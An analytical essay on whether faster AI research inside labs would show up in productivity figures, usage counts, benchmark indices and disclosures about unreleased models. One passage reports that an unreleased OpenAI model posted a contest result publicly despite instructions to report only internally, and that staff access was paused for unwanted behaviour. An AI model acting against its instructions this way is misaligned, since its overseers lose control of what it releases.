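Suppose a firm makes $100 million worth of goods a year and then assigns 5 percent of its staff to reorganising the business around AI. Output falls to $95 million while hours worked stay the same, so measured productivity falls 5 percent. But the firm has also produced something like $5 million of reorganisation, which the measure doesn't count. Two years later, the reorganisation has raised output to $108 million. Measured productivity is now 8 percent higher than at the start, but part of that gain is a return on the uncounted investment. Plotted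 over time, measured productivity roughly follows a J shape.

Samuels and colleagues' estimate for company data is one of the few that official statisticians have made of such hidden investment. It covers data in general, not AI. The correction slightly lowers TFP growth over 22 years, as expected once firms are past the dip and collecting the returns. But an average over two decades can't show how deep a dip was, which is what someone reading productivity figures in 2026 would want to know.

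Because of the J-curve, a burst of much better models could lower measured productivity growth in its first years, while many firms reorganise. A fall in productivity growth is therefore only weak evidence against faster research, and it isn't evidence for it either, because recessions and bad management also lower productivity. The J-curve also doesn't begin until the lab releases the model.

### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

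In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the economist William Nordhaus tried to use economic data to find out whether a much larger acceleration was coming. He defines a singularity as the time when economic growth passes 20 percent a year. In his model, if information technology substitutes easily for labour, cheaper computers do a growing share of the work and produce more computers, and growth accelerates without limit. If it doesn't, labour becomes the bottleneck, and further progress in computing eventually stops mattering.

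He first tested whether consumers shift their spending towards the goods whose prices fall fastest. If they did, the whole economy would eventually grow at the pace of its fastest sectors. In data on 89 categories of consumer spending since 1929, the goods with the fastest-falling prices lost a little of their share of spending. He then ran six tests on the production side.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | American data | Result |
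|---|---|---|
| Capital substitutes easily for labour | Earlier studies and recent figures | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth speeds up | TFP by decade, 1890–2014 | Negative: growth peaked in the 1950s |
| Capital takes a rising share of income | Income shares, 1948–2015 | Positive: up almost 0.5 points a year since 2000 |
| Capital grows faster and faster relative to output | Capital and output since 1960 | Negative: the overall ratio fell slowly |
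| Information technology makes up more of all capital | Private assets, from 1960 | Positive |
| Unmeasured gains from information technology surface in other industries | TFP growth outside information technology | Negative |

Nordhaus extended the trend for the two positive tests. In his simulations, the acceleration becomes obvious once capital takes about 80 percent of income. At the recent rate, capital would reach that share around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information technology's share of capital would take more than a century to get that high. He concluded that the singularity was not near.

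That was a fair reading of the data he had, but his tests concern the end of a long process. In his main simulation, technology improves by 10 percent a year from the start, and growth takes about 70 years to soar. An economist running the tests in the first few decades of that simulation would find capital's share rising slowly and growth fairly normal, and could not tell that growth would later soar.

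The model also cannot represent a change in the pace of research. *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, points out that growth accelerates in the model even though the rate of innovation stays constant. The acceleration comes entirely from capital replacing labour. A lab that doubled its research speed would correspond to a jump in the rate of innovation from 10 percent to a higher figure, and none of the six tests measures such a jump.

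Passing the tests would be about as uninformative as failing them. Nordhaus notes that rising productivity growth could have other causes, and that some of the increase in capital's share may be due to housing or poor measurement. Information technology's share of capital would rise if labs bought more servers, whether or not the servers sped up their research.

### The case that it must show up eventually

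A large and lasting acceleration in research will eventually show up in productivity statistics. If research runs at several times its old pace for years, the results should at some point let firms produce more, or produce the same for less. Labs that find research more rewarding will also want to spend more on it. Cunningham and colleagues describe this as an economic feedback loop, in which better models bring in revenue that pays for more computing power. They consider it self-evident that this is already happening at individual AI firms, but they expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the one inside the lab.

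Bontadini and colleagues argue that AI is already visible in American productivity. Labour productivity growth rose from 0.8 percent a year in 2012–17 to 2.0 percent in 2017–24, and TFP growth rose from 0.4 to 0.9 percent. They attribute half of the rise in labour productivity growth to making and using software. They also expect AI's benefits to spread faster than steam's did, because software production and delivery already make up about 4 percent of GDP in some economies, a share that steam engines took a century to reach.

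The argument about speed is good, but the attribution to AI is more doubtful. The data cover software of every kind, from payroll systems to chatbots, and the industries used to represent software producers include newspaper publishers. Much of the period also came before ChatGPT. Even if the attribution to AI is right, the figures reflect the models on sale, not the pace of the labs' own research.

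### How long the silence could last

The delay has three parts. A lab may use a model for months before releasing it, as OpenAI did for half a year with GPT-4. Firms then need time to put it to use. Finally, statisticians need enough years of data to tell a new trend from an ordinary run of good years.

The last part is easy to underestimate. Suppose annual TFP growth typically strays by one percentage point from its long-run average, because of recessions, recoveries and measurement error. The average of several years is more reliable than a single year, but only in proportion to the square root of their number. For a rise in growth to stand out at twice the typical error, the number of years needed is

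years = (2 × typical error ÷ rise in growth)²

| Rise in annual TFP growth | Years of data needed |
|---|---|
| 0.2 points | 100 |
| 0.5 points | 16 |
| 1 point | 4 |
| 2 points | 1 |

How soon an acceleration becomes visible therefore depends heavily on what AI is worth to the economy, and economists disagree widely about that. Bontadini and colleagues cite forecasts that AI will add between 0.12 and 3.5 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth over the next decade. They also give the arithmetic behind one of the cautious estimates. It assumes that AI can help with about 30 percent of tasks, that firms will find it profitable to automate about 20 percent of those, and that automating them will cut their costs by about 30 percent. Multiplying these figures gives a gain of about 1.8 percent over ten years, or 0.18 points a year.

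Suppose faster research shortens those ten years to five and, optimistically, that firms keep up. The annual gain would double to 0.36 points, but the extra 0.18 points would last for five years and take more than a century of data to detect. If the most optimistic forecast is right, the same doubling would add 3.5 points a year, which could be detected with a single year of data.

An acceleration that eventually adds a full percentage point to annual growth would take roughly seven to ten years to show up in productivity statistics. That includes half a year inside the lab, two to five years for firms to adopt the results, four years of data and some time for publication. The adoption time is a guess, and an optimistic one given how long steam and electricity took. Something like Nordhaus's singularity would be much quicker to detect once it reached the economy, because output growing by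 20 percent a year would be unmistakable in the first quarterly release.

Investment would probably react sooner than productivity, because labs can order servers long before their customers have reorganised their work. But higher investment would not necessarily mean faster research, because labs also spend more when research gets harder. Prices might fall early too, but only for models that labs had decided to sell, and only if they sold them cheaply.

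Ten more years of flat TFP growth would be strong evidence against the kind of acceleration in the example, one that began around now, lasted, produced models that labs released, and made those models much more useful to ordinary firms. The likelihood ratio would by then have fallen well below 1. But flat growth would still be quite compatible with a narrow acceleration that improved algorithms and little else.

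Steady TFP growth would also be compatible with a temporary acceleration in research. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models research in which each improvement speeds up the next while further progress gets harder. In that model, research can start to amplify itself before anyone sees it accelerate, and growing difficulty can later end the amplification. A lab might double its speed in 2026, run into harder problems in 2028 and return to its old pace by 2030, without TFP growth ever changing by more than the usual error.

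## User counts, revenue and the scores of released models

AI labs and the firms that handle their customers' payments publish figures much faster than statistical offices do. Nearly all of these figures describe customers, so they share some of the limitations of an adoption survey. The scores of released models are more informative because they measure capability itself.

### A billion users and a thousand researchers

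ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and more than 800 million in October 2025, according to figures OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave at a developer event (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog*). The count reached 900 million in late February 2026, and The Information reported on 28 July that it was close to 1 billion, seven months after OpenAI's target date for reaching that number. According to CTV News, OpenAI has also announced "more than one billion active users". The quoted announcement doesn't include the word "weekly", so this figure may not be a weekly count.

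A user count treats every person equally, however much they use the model. Token counts measure usage better. Tokens are the chunks of text that a model reads and writes, each roughly three-quarters of an English word. OpenAI sometimes reports how many tokens pass through its API, the interface that lets customers' software call its models. The table combines Altman's figures with later ones from OpenAI.

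| | Weekly ChatGPT users | API tokens per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100 million | 200 million |
| October 2025 | over 800 million | 6 billion |
| Spring 2026 | over 900 million | over 15 billion |

Users grew ninefold over the whole period, and tokens 75-fold.

Suppose a lab with a billion weekly users has 1,000 researchers who each run 50 agents around the clock. If the lab counted the researchers as weekly users, they would make up one in a million of the total, whether they ran one agent each or 500. But if each agent reads and writes 20,000 tokens a minute, the 50,000 agents process 1 billion tokens a minute, about a fifteenth of OpenAI's API traffic in spring 2026. With 500 agents per researcher, they would process 10 billion, about two-thirds of that traffic.

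A token count could therefore show a large increase in internal use, but only if it included tokens used by the lab's own agents. OpenAI's figure covers the API, which researchers working on an internal system can bypass. Token counts also measure volume rather than results, and a better model may need fewer tokens to do the same job.

### Whose conversations the usage studies sample

Labs also study what people use their models for. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used a model to classify one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations. The paper covered only consumer plans, leaving out business, enterprise and education accounts. It also excluded people under 18, people who had opted out of sharing their messages for training, logged-out users, deleted conversations, and closed or banned accounts.

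This list of exclusions does not include OpenAI's employees, so the sample could contain messages a researcher there sent from a personal account to plan a holiday, but not the researcher's work on an internal system. Only 4.2 percent of the messages concerned computer programming, so most of the sample has little to do with AI research.

The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on the use of Anthropic's Claude models, includes much more technical work. The January edition, *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026), uses samples of conversations on the Claude.ai website and of traffic from customers who use Anthropic's own API. The June edition (Anthropic, 2026) also covers two products in which Claude works as an agent: Claude Code, which it reports separately, and Cowork, which it groups with ordinary chat. Its main text gives no rule for including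 or excluding employees' traffic.

Including employees in the sample would probably not help much, because the index mostly reports shares of use. If their traffic grew tenfold, the share of coding might rise, but it can also rise for ordinary reasons. In the March edition, Anthropic (2026) found that coding was moving from the website to the API as customers adopted Claude Code, which splits a job into many small API calls. The classifier labels these calls as separate tasks.

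Message counts become less informative as people delegate more. In the June data, a typical chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 exchanges, while a typical Claude Code session that produced a blog post had one human prompt.

Some of the use in the index is AI research. In the March edition, it was among the kinds of request made by the longest-standing users. But customers can only use released models. Appel and colleagues' data come from November 2025, just before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. The company must have had that model nearly ready by then, and its staff may already have been working with it, but customers' conversations could not reflect it.

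### What customers pay for

Ramp, which handles card and bill payments for businesses, publishes a monthly index of the share that pay for AI. The index is based on payment records, so it doesn't depend on how a manager understands a survey question. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* puts the share at 46.6 percent for December 2025, compared with about 18 percent in the BTOS. Ramp blames the survey's old wording for years of low official figures. But the 18 percent already reflects the new wording, so much of the remaining gap probably comes from differences between Ramp's customers and businesses overall.

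Ramp also breaks its index down by vendor. In December, 36.8 percent of businesses paid OpenAI, 16.7 percent paid Anthropic and 4.3 percent paid Google, though Ramp thinks it undercounts businesses that get Google's models free with other software. These shares add up to more than the overall 46.6 percent because some businesses pay several vendors. Each share still records only whether a business paid that vendor, and a lab doesn't pay a vendor to use its own model.

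Revenue does reflect heavy use by customers. Labs often report it as a run rate, which is revenue from a recent short period scaled up to a year. OpenAI said its test of advertising in ChatGPT had passed $100 million in annual recurring revenue in under six weeks, which means it was taking in around $8 million a month. Run rates for OpenAI and Anthropic come from company announcements or journalists' unnamed sources and are generally unaudited.

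Faster research could even reduce revenue for a time. A lab that sells $2 billion of AI services a month and has no spare servers might lose $200 million a month in sales if it moved a tenth of the servers it uses for customers to research. Its annual run rate would then fall from $24 billion to $21.6 billion. Outsiders would probably conclude that a rival had taken its customers, which is usually the better explanation for a fall in revenue. The share of businesses paying OpenAI fell in two of the three months before December 2025 and then reached a record, which can be explained without a hidden change in research.

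### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark stops being useful once the best models get nearly everything right. Epoch AI therefore combines results from over three dozen benchmarks in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and requires at least four scores for each model. The method uses models tested on several benchmarks to estimate how hard each benchmark is, which makes it possible to compare models tested on different ones. The scale is arbitrary. Globaia, which charts the index, explains that it is anchored by Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and that a score is meaningful only relative to other models' scores. Earlier scores can shift by a few points when Epoch AI recalculates the index.

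According to Epoch AI's data up to 1 September 2026, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "thinking" model. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, up from about 8 before.

The ECI can therefore detect an acceleration, which none of the adoption or productivity figures has done. Epoch AI notes that the acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of thinking models and with labs' growing use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. That suggests a better training method, but the index alone can't show whether AI systems helped find it. Epoch AI introduced the ECI only in October 2025, so nobody could have used it to detect the acceleration as it happened.

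Since then, the best score has risen at a nearly constant rate. It rose 14.8 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Meanwhile, user growth slowed. ChatGPT's weekly users grew by about 29 percent in the seven months to February 2026, but by about 11 percent in the next five. The number of users is therefore a poor guide to capability, even for released models.

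### What a steady index rules out

If a lab doubled its research speed, the ECI might not rise twice as fast, because labs also improve their models by training them with more computing power. If half of the usual 14 points a year came from research and half from computing power, doubling research speed would raise the pace to 21 points a year. If all of it came from research, the pace would rise to 28.

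If one lab had doubled its research speed when GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and had sold every improvement immediately, the best score by 9 June 2026 would have been about 168 at the slower of these rates and 173 at the faster. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released that day, scored 162.5, with a 90 percent interval from Epoch AI of 159.3 to 165.8. This is good evidence that no such acceleration had reached the market.

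It is weaker evidence about the research itself. Each new point may take more work than the last, in which case labs could be speeding up just to stay at 14 points a year. They could also be keeping their best models back. Epoch AI places each model at its release date, so the slope of the index depends on the delay between finishing a model and releasing it:

slope of the index = pace inside the lab × (1 − yearly growth in the delay, in years)

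A constant release delay moves the line of released models' scores to the right without changing its slope. But if the pace inside the lab is 28 points a year and the delay grows by half a year every year, the slope is 28 × (1 − 0.5), or 14 points a year, the same as before the acceleration. After two years, the lead of the lab's best internal model over its best released one would have grown by 28 points, which is more than the gap between o1-mini and Claude Fable 5.

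A steady index is therefore weaker evidence against a research speedup the more likely labs are to hold models back. Suppose an index this steady would appear 50 percent of the time if research had kept its normal pace, but only 5 percent of the time if the pace had doubled and labs had sold the results promptly. The likelihood ratio is 0.1, which lowers a 20 percent estimated probability of a doubling to about 2 percent. Now suppose that a lab whose research pace had doubled would have a 50 percent chance of holding back enough to keep the index looking normal. The ratio rises to 0.55, and the same 20 percent estimate falls only to 12 percent.

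The index also can't rise between record-setting releases, even if research continues inside the labs. No model in Epoch AI's data beat Claude Fable 5 between 9 June and 1 September 2026, and OpenAI's o1 held the record for more than three months from December 2024.

### How long could a lab afford to wait?

The obvious objection is that labs face financial pressure to release models, a point Field, Douglas and Krueger's interviewees raised. Customers can leave for a rival, and OpenAI was already facing more competition when it missed its user target. The pattern of releases also fits strong commercial pressure. Thirteen models set a new ECI record between September 2024 and June 2026, one every 53 days on average, and ten of them were OpenAI's.

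Frequent releases don't prove that the models are recent. A lab could release a model every two months and always be selling what its researchers had a year earlier. To keep its customers, it has to match its rivals' products, which may be much less capable than its own best model. Strong sales of existing models also make it easier for a lab to hold back newer ones, and OpenAI's API traffic grew two and a half times between October 2025 and spring 2026. A system built to do AI research might not have many outside buyers.

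Still, commercial pressure limits how long an acceleration could go unnoticed. Suppose it keeps the delay at six months, as with GPT-4, so that if research doubles in July 2026, released models start to improve faster on 1 January 2027. Epoch AI's trend line gives a score of about 170 for that date, and the 90 percent prediction interval for a new record reaches up to 176.4. If the best score then rose by 28 points a year, it would pass the top of the interval after about seven months. At 21 points a year, it would take about 18 months, because the interval widens as the trend line extends further.

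The acceleration would stand out after 13 months in the faster case and about two years in the slower one, including the six months inside the lab. Several records in a row near the top of the interval would raise suspicion sooner. Productivity statistics, by comparison, might need seven to ten years.

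## Models used inside AI labs before release

The estimate of how soon faster research would show up in released models' scores used a six-month release delay based only on GPT-4. Labs have since disclosed several more cases, and the delays vary too much to treat GPT-4's as standard.

| Model | First known internal use or test | First public disclosure | Release | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 2022, when training finished | March 2023 | March 2023 | About 6 months to release |
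| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026 (system card) | Selected partners only | 42 days to disclosure |
| Long-horizon model (OpenAI) | By May 2026 | May 2026 | None known | At least 2 months without release |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | By early August 2026 | By 7 August 2026 | 3 September 2026, with cyber functions restricted | At least 27 days to release |
| Research version of Claude (Anthropic) | Unknown | By 8 September 2026 | None known | Unknown |
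| Mathematics model (OpenAI) | 1 September 2026, four days into training | 8 September 2026 | None by 29 November 2026 | 7 days to disclosure, at least 89 without release |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) | Unknown | By September 2026 | Shelved in September 2026 | Unknown |

Only GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra have release dates that allow a full delay to be calculated, and the figure for Astra is a minimum because OpenAI must have had some version of the model before August. The research version of Claude is the least documented case. *AI is changing math* (Axios, 2026) mentions it among recent advances in mathematics.

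### What outsiders knew, and when

Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February, after a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage the company's own systems. It disclosed this on 7 April in its *System Card* (2026), where it also said it would not release the model generally, largely because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The BTOS adoption rate stayed within its recent range over those six weeks, a period long enough for three rounds of the survey. Meanwhile, Anthropic's staff came to use the model "quite broadly", often with less human involvement than earlier models had needed, according to a passage reproduced in the forum post *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*.

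OpenAI publicised a result from its long-horizon model, which can work on one task for hours or days, before disclosing that staff were using the model. In May 2026, the company announced that an unreleased model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. Two months later, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reported that the company had given staff limited access to this model, paused that access because of unwanted behaviour, and restored it after adding safeguards. Outsiders therefore learned of the pause several weeks after it had ended.

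The same model also contributed to AI research outside OpenAI. During an internal test, it found an improvement for the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It posted the result publicly, despite instructions to report only inside the company. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other contestants had already seen it, and six successive record submissions cited it. One came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same contest. The contest is far removed from a frontier lab's main research, but other people found the unreleased model's improvement worth using. Unreleased models also caused real security incidents in 2026, so a model can affect outsiders before its maker sells it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* warns that the risks of internal testing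 grow with capability.

OpenAI disclosed Astra's capabilities much sooner. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that tests over the previous few days had left the company unable to rule out a "critical" level of cyber capability. By 1 September, OpenAI believed that the model had reached that level, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the release began on 3 September with a limited set of organisations, and its *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI restricted access to the strongest cyber functions. For most customers, 3 September therefore marks the start of a staged release of a restricted model, and they still cannot use the full model.

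OpenAI's *Safety overview* for the release called Astra the most capable model the company had ever "broadly deployed", but OpenAI was already training a model that it would soon describe as significantly more capable. Anyone who tested Astra on 3 September was therefore measuring the best model OpenAI sold rather than the best one it had, and the public learned of the stronger model five days later.

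### The mathematics model

OpenAI began training this model on 28 August, according to NDTV Profit's *What's Navier-Stokes?*. On 1 September, the company heard rumours that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematics questions that each carry a $1 million prize. It set the model to work on all the problems that were still open. After 88 hours, about 10,000 agents working together reached an answer to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations for fluid flow can break down. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating and verifying the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI released the paper and the Lean proof on 8 September in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026).

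The agents wrote about 300 billion tokens across all the problems they attempted. Over 88 hours, that averages 57 million a minute, or about 0.4 percent of the 15 billion a minute that passed through OpenAI's API in the spring. Their full share would be higher, because this figure excludes the large amount of text they read. But if OpenAI had included only their output in its usage figures, the increase would have been too small to notice.

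A dispute over the proof's origins began at once. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge (who works for Anthropic) had spent almost a year on related problems, using OpenAI's products as they worked. According to a statement quoted in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026), Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether it had trained its model on their sessions and got no answer on that point. *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* (Howlett, 2026) reports that OpenAI denied all the allegations. The company maintained that neither its agents nor its researchers had seen the pair's work before publication, but it did not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models, according to N+'s *¿En Qué Consiste el Problema del Milenio 'Navier Stokes'?*. Outsiders can check the proof, but this can't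 settle the dispute because the proof contains no record of the model's training data.

Later in September, OpenAI claimed that an internal model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems in less than a month of training, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. OpenAI didn't identify the problems, so mathematicians could not yet check the claim.

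On 6 October, OpenAI published mathematics manuscripts produced by an unreleased model, alongside *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the 722 manuscripts form 372 families of related results and came from a test in which OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. The number of families is about 9 percent of the number of problems, but this isn't a success rate, because one family may cover several problems and OpenAI published only the results it considered significant.

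OpenAI also published summaries of the model's reasoning for ten of the families and estimated that the average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its premium product. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, it left out the model's name, the prompts and the amount of computing used on each problem. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, also wanted to see the problems the model had failed to solve. Without them, readers cannot tell how often the model fails.

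About 42 percent of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Within two days of publication, OpenAI withdrew three papers in which experts found a significant error, and it later corrected others. Sutherland expected most of the results to be right or fixable but worried about the majority that no computer had checked.

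Press accounts disagree about whether OpenAI's outside advisers endorsed the results. Engadget says the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, a panel of mathematicians, confirmed them, while International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the group has not endorsed them. The second account is more likely to be right, since OpenAI claims only to have taken the group's advice on how to release the results.

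On the day the manuscripts appeared, a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean proof for Navier–Stokes did not match the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code probably does solve the problem, but by a different argument from the paper's. OpenAI responded that its models may have found two proofs.

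Nobody outside OpenAI has been able to check how the model works. OpenAI told *Scientific American* that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. Sutherland advised treating such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the results.

On 26 October, OpenAI announced that one of its unreleased models had solved part of another Millennium Prize Problem, on the mathematical foundations of particle physics. This time the company kept the 1,147-page written proof private and asked five physicists to assess the result. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they accepted it on 10 November, after checking that the Lean version corresponded to the actual problem. The physicists published the Lean code, about a million lines, but admitted that they didn't fully understand the written proof. By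 the end of November, 12 weeks after the first announcement, the model behind the 722 manuscripts was still not on sale.

In mathematics, unlike most fields, outsiders can establish part of what an unreleased model can do without having access to it, because a correct proof of an old problem is hard to fake. AI research offers few equivalents, since a lab that finds a better training method has good reason to keep it secret. In November, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, found with Claude's help. It isn't clear how much skill at proofs helps with building AI. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* considers it possible that this kind of ability will speed up AI research, and equally possible that it won't extend far beyond mathematics and coding.

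### Unfinished, or already at work?

A lab can have a model for months while staff are still training it or looking for faults. The length of time OpenAI had GPT-4 before release therefore doesn't show how much of the company's research the model did. OpenAI's August announcement about Astra covered test results, not what employees were using it for.

Mythos Preview was clearly in use, but its value for research was easy to overestimate. In the first weeks, several people at Anthropic claimed that the model had made major research contributions on its own, but these claims did not hold up on inspection, according to the system card passage quoted in *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*. If Anthropic had published a count of enthusiastic staff reports in early March, outsiders would have overestimated the model's contribution.

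A model can also do valuable work before its training ends. The mathematics model had been in training for about a week when its agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, so the end date of its training would have been a poor guide to when that work began.

A lab's current model speeds up its research if the next model would arrive later without staff having access to the current one. A model that designs experiments or writes training code that researchers keep would pass this test, but one that is only waiting for safety testing would not. There is not enough public information to apply the test properly to any of the cases in the table. The NanoGPT result comes closest because other people adopted it, but they were contestants, not the researchers working on OpenAI's next model.

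### Why the table can't give a typical delay

The table is longer than it could have been in 2025, when Stix and colleagues found little public evidence. But it contains only cases that somebody made public, usually because they had an impressive result or a danger to explain. If staff quietly used a model for two months before an ordinary release, the lab would rarely report when they had started.

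Disclosed cases can make long delays between internal use and release look too common and still understate how many there are. Suppose labs finish 20 models in a year. Sixteen go on sale after two months, and nobody outside asks when staff began using them. The other four stay inside for a year. Labs announce two of these because of a mathematical result or a security risk, and nobody hears of the other two. Someone who collects the documented cases will find only two models, both with a delay of a year, although the typical delay is two months, and will miss half of the long delays.

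Models still awaiting release also make the average delay hard to calculate. Leaving them out omits the longest waits. Counting the mathematics model's delay as 89 days treats the model as if it had been released on 29 November, although its final delay could be 100 days or several years.

A lab that withholds one model can still give customers a better one later. Anthropic never put Mythos Preview on general sale, but on 9 June, 15 weeks after that model entered internal use, it released a successor, Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 is a version of a newer model with safeguards that block work in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic offers a less restricted version, Mythos 5, only to trusted partners.

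Outsiders sometimes can't calculate the delay before a model's release because the lab hasn't named the model. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* presented an internal model's attempts at ten research-level mathematics problems. The model that earned a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad was also unreleased and was not the forthcoming GPT-5, according to *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*. Either model could have gone on sale later under a product name, perhaps after more training. Unless OpenAI identifies the products that came from them, an outsider can't tell whether it shelved these models or released them a few months later.

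## What AI labs report about the automation of their own research

The date a lab's staff got a new model doesn't show how much research the model then did. In September 2026, two labs published measurements that come closer to showing this. On 6 September, OpenAI described how its researchers use agents, and on 17 September, Anthropic released an index of how much of its research its Claude models lead. METR added an outside assessment of Anthropic in November.

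The figures are easy to misread because they cover four different quantities. Use is how much the agents run, in hours, tokens or dollars. Output is what people and agents produce, such as code and experiments. Research progress is how fast the lab's best models improve. Progress caused by AI is the part of that improvement that the staff would not have achieved without AI.

Agent hours, code output and the speed of model improvement can grow at very different rates in the same lab. Suppose agents run for ten times as many hours as a year ago, the lab produces three times as much code, and its models improve 1.5 times as fast. If hiring alone would have made them improve 1.2 times as fast, AI has sped up the research by a factor of 1.25. A journalist could accurately report any of these four figures.

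### One agent around the clock

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) compares the hours agents run with the hours people work. Before June 2026, agents in the research organisation ran for fewer total hours than people worked. By mid-August, the organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every human workday.

One agent per researcher, running for about three-quarters of the week, would be enough to produce 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday, because agents can run day and night. If researchers work five eight-hour days, the ratio comes to 124 agent-hours per researcher, out of 168 hours in a week. An hour in which an agent repairs a broken experiment also counts the same as an hour in which it repeats a failed command.

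OpenAI also valued its researchers' use of inference (running trained models) at the prices it charges API customers. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, those rates come to $150,000 and $1.75 million. List prices are a sensible way to combine tokens from cheap and expensive models, but OpenAI doesn't pay them, so its true cost may be quite different. The gap between researchers is more informative than the dollar amounts. Heavy users consume over 11 times as much as the typical researcher, so the organisation's total reflects their usage more than that of everyone else.

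OpenAI counts anyone in its research organisation as a "researcher", including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. Its figures cover most but not all agent use.

Anthropic published a different count. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. If that number held around the clock, it would equal 90,000 eight-hour agent-workdays a day. Split among a hypothetical 3,000 people, that would be 30 agent-workdays each, about ten times OpenAI's ratio. This doesn't show that Anthropic was ten times as automated, because the 3,000 is a made-up figure and the two labs may differ on when an agent counts as running.

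Use of agents has also grown among developers who only have access to released models. Willison (2026) remarks that agents took off this year at OpenAI and for nearly everyone else who writes software. OpenAI's researchers increased their use faster than its other teams did, but some of that increase would probably have happened with publicly available products.

OpenAI also sorted agent tokens by task, using Epoch AI's list of research tasks, which has six phases: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Epoch AI had suggested classifying internal usage logs this way. In January, most of the tokens went to research and infrastructure code. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring experiments as they ran. High-level planning still made up a minimal fraction of the tokens.

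Token counts are a poor measure of planning, though, because a decision to abandon a project may take one sentence, while the project's code takes thousands of lines. Agents could influence many decisions and still use hardly any tokens on them. OpenAI says that people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. This is only a statement, but it is better evidence of who does the planning than the token count.

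The most persuasive of these statistics may be the fall in the number of technical questions that OpenAI researchers post to an internal support channel. Several teams that held office hours for people struggling with experiments also saw attendance decline, and one has stopped holding them. OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the questions. Agents therefore seem to be providing help that colleagues used to provide, which a rising token count alone can't show.

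### When a person has to step in

OpenAI also tried to measure whether agents succeed at what researchers ask of them. It used an AI classifier to examine agent sessions, grouped the tasks by how long a person would need to do them, and analyzed those whose outcome it could determine. From January to July, success rates generally rose in several groups. But over the latest six months, people still intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group.

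This figure can be read optimistically or pessimistically. A researcher who hands over most of a day's work and sometimes gets it back finished, without having to step in, has saved a lot of time. But the figure leaves out failed tasks. If agents attempt 100 such tasks, succeed at 60 and need help with 35 of those, they have completed only 25 alone. The figure also doesn't show how much time was saved, because a ten-second correction and a two-hour rescue both count as interventions.

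Sessions with uncertain outcomes are also missing, probably including much of the research in which nobody yet knows whether an idea was good. Task choice affects the trend as well, since success rates can rise because researchers have learned which tasks not to give agents, or stay flat because researchers have started assigning harder ones.

Based on its measurements, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The intervention figure is for tasks shorter than that. A system can be useful under supervision and still fail badly alone, so OpenAI's claim is compatible with the agents' failures in Narayanan and Kapoor's experiment, where the questions were open-ended and no supervisor stopped the agents when they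 turned to poor data.

### How much of the work does Claude lead?

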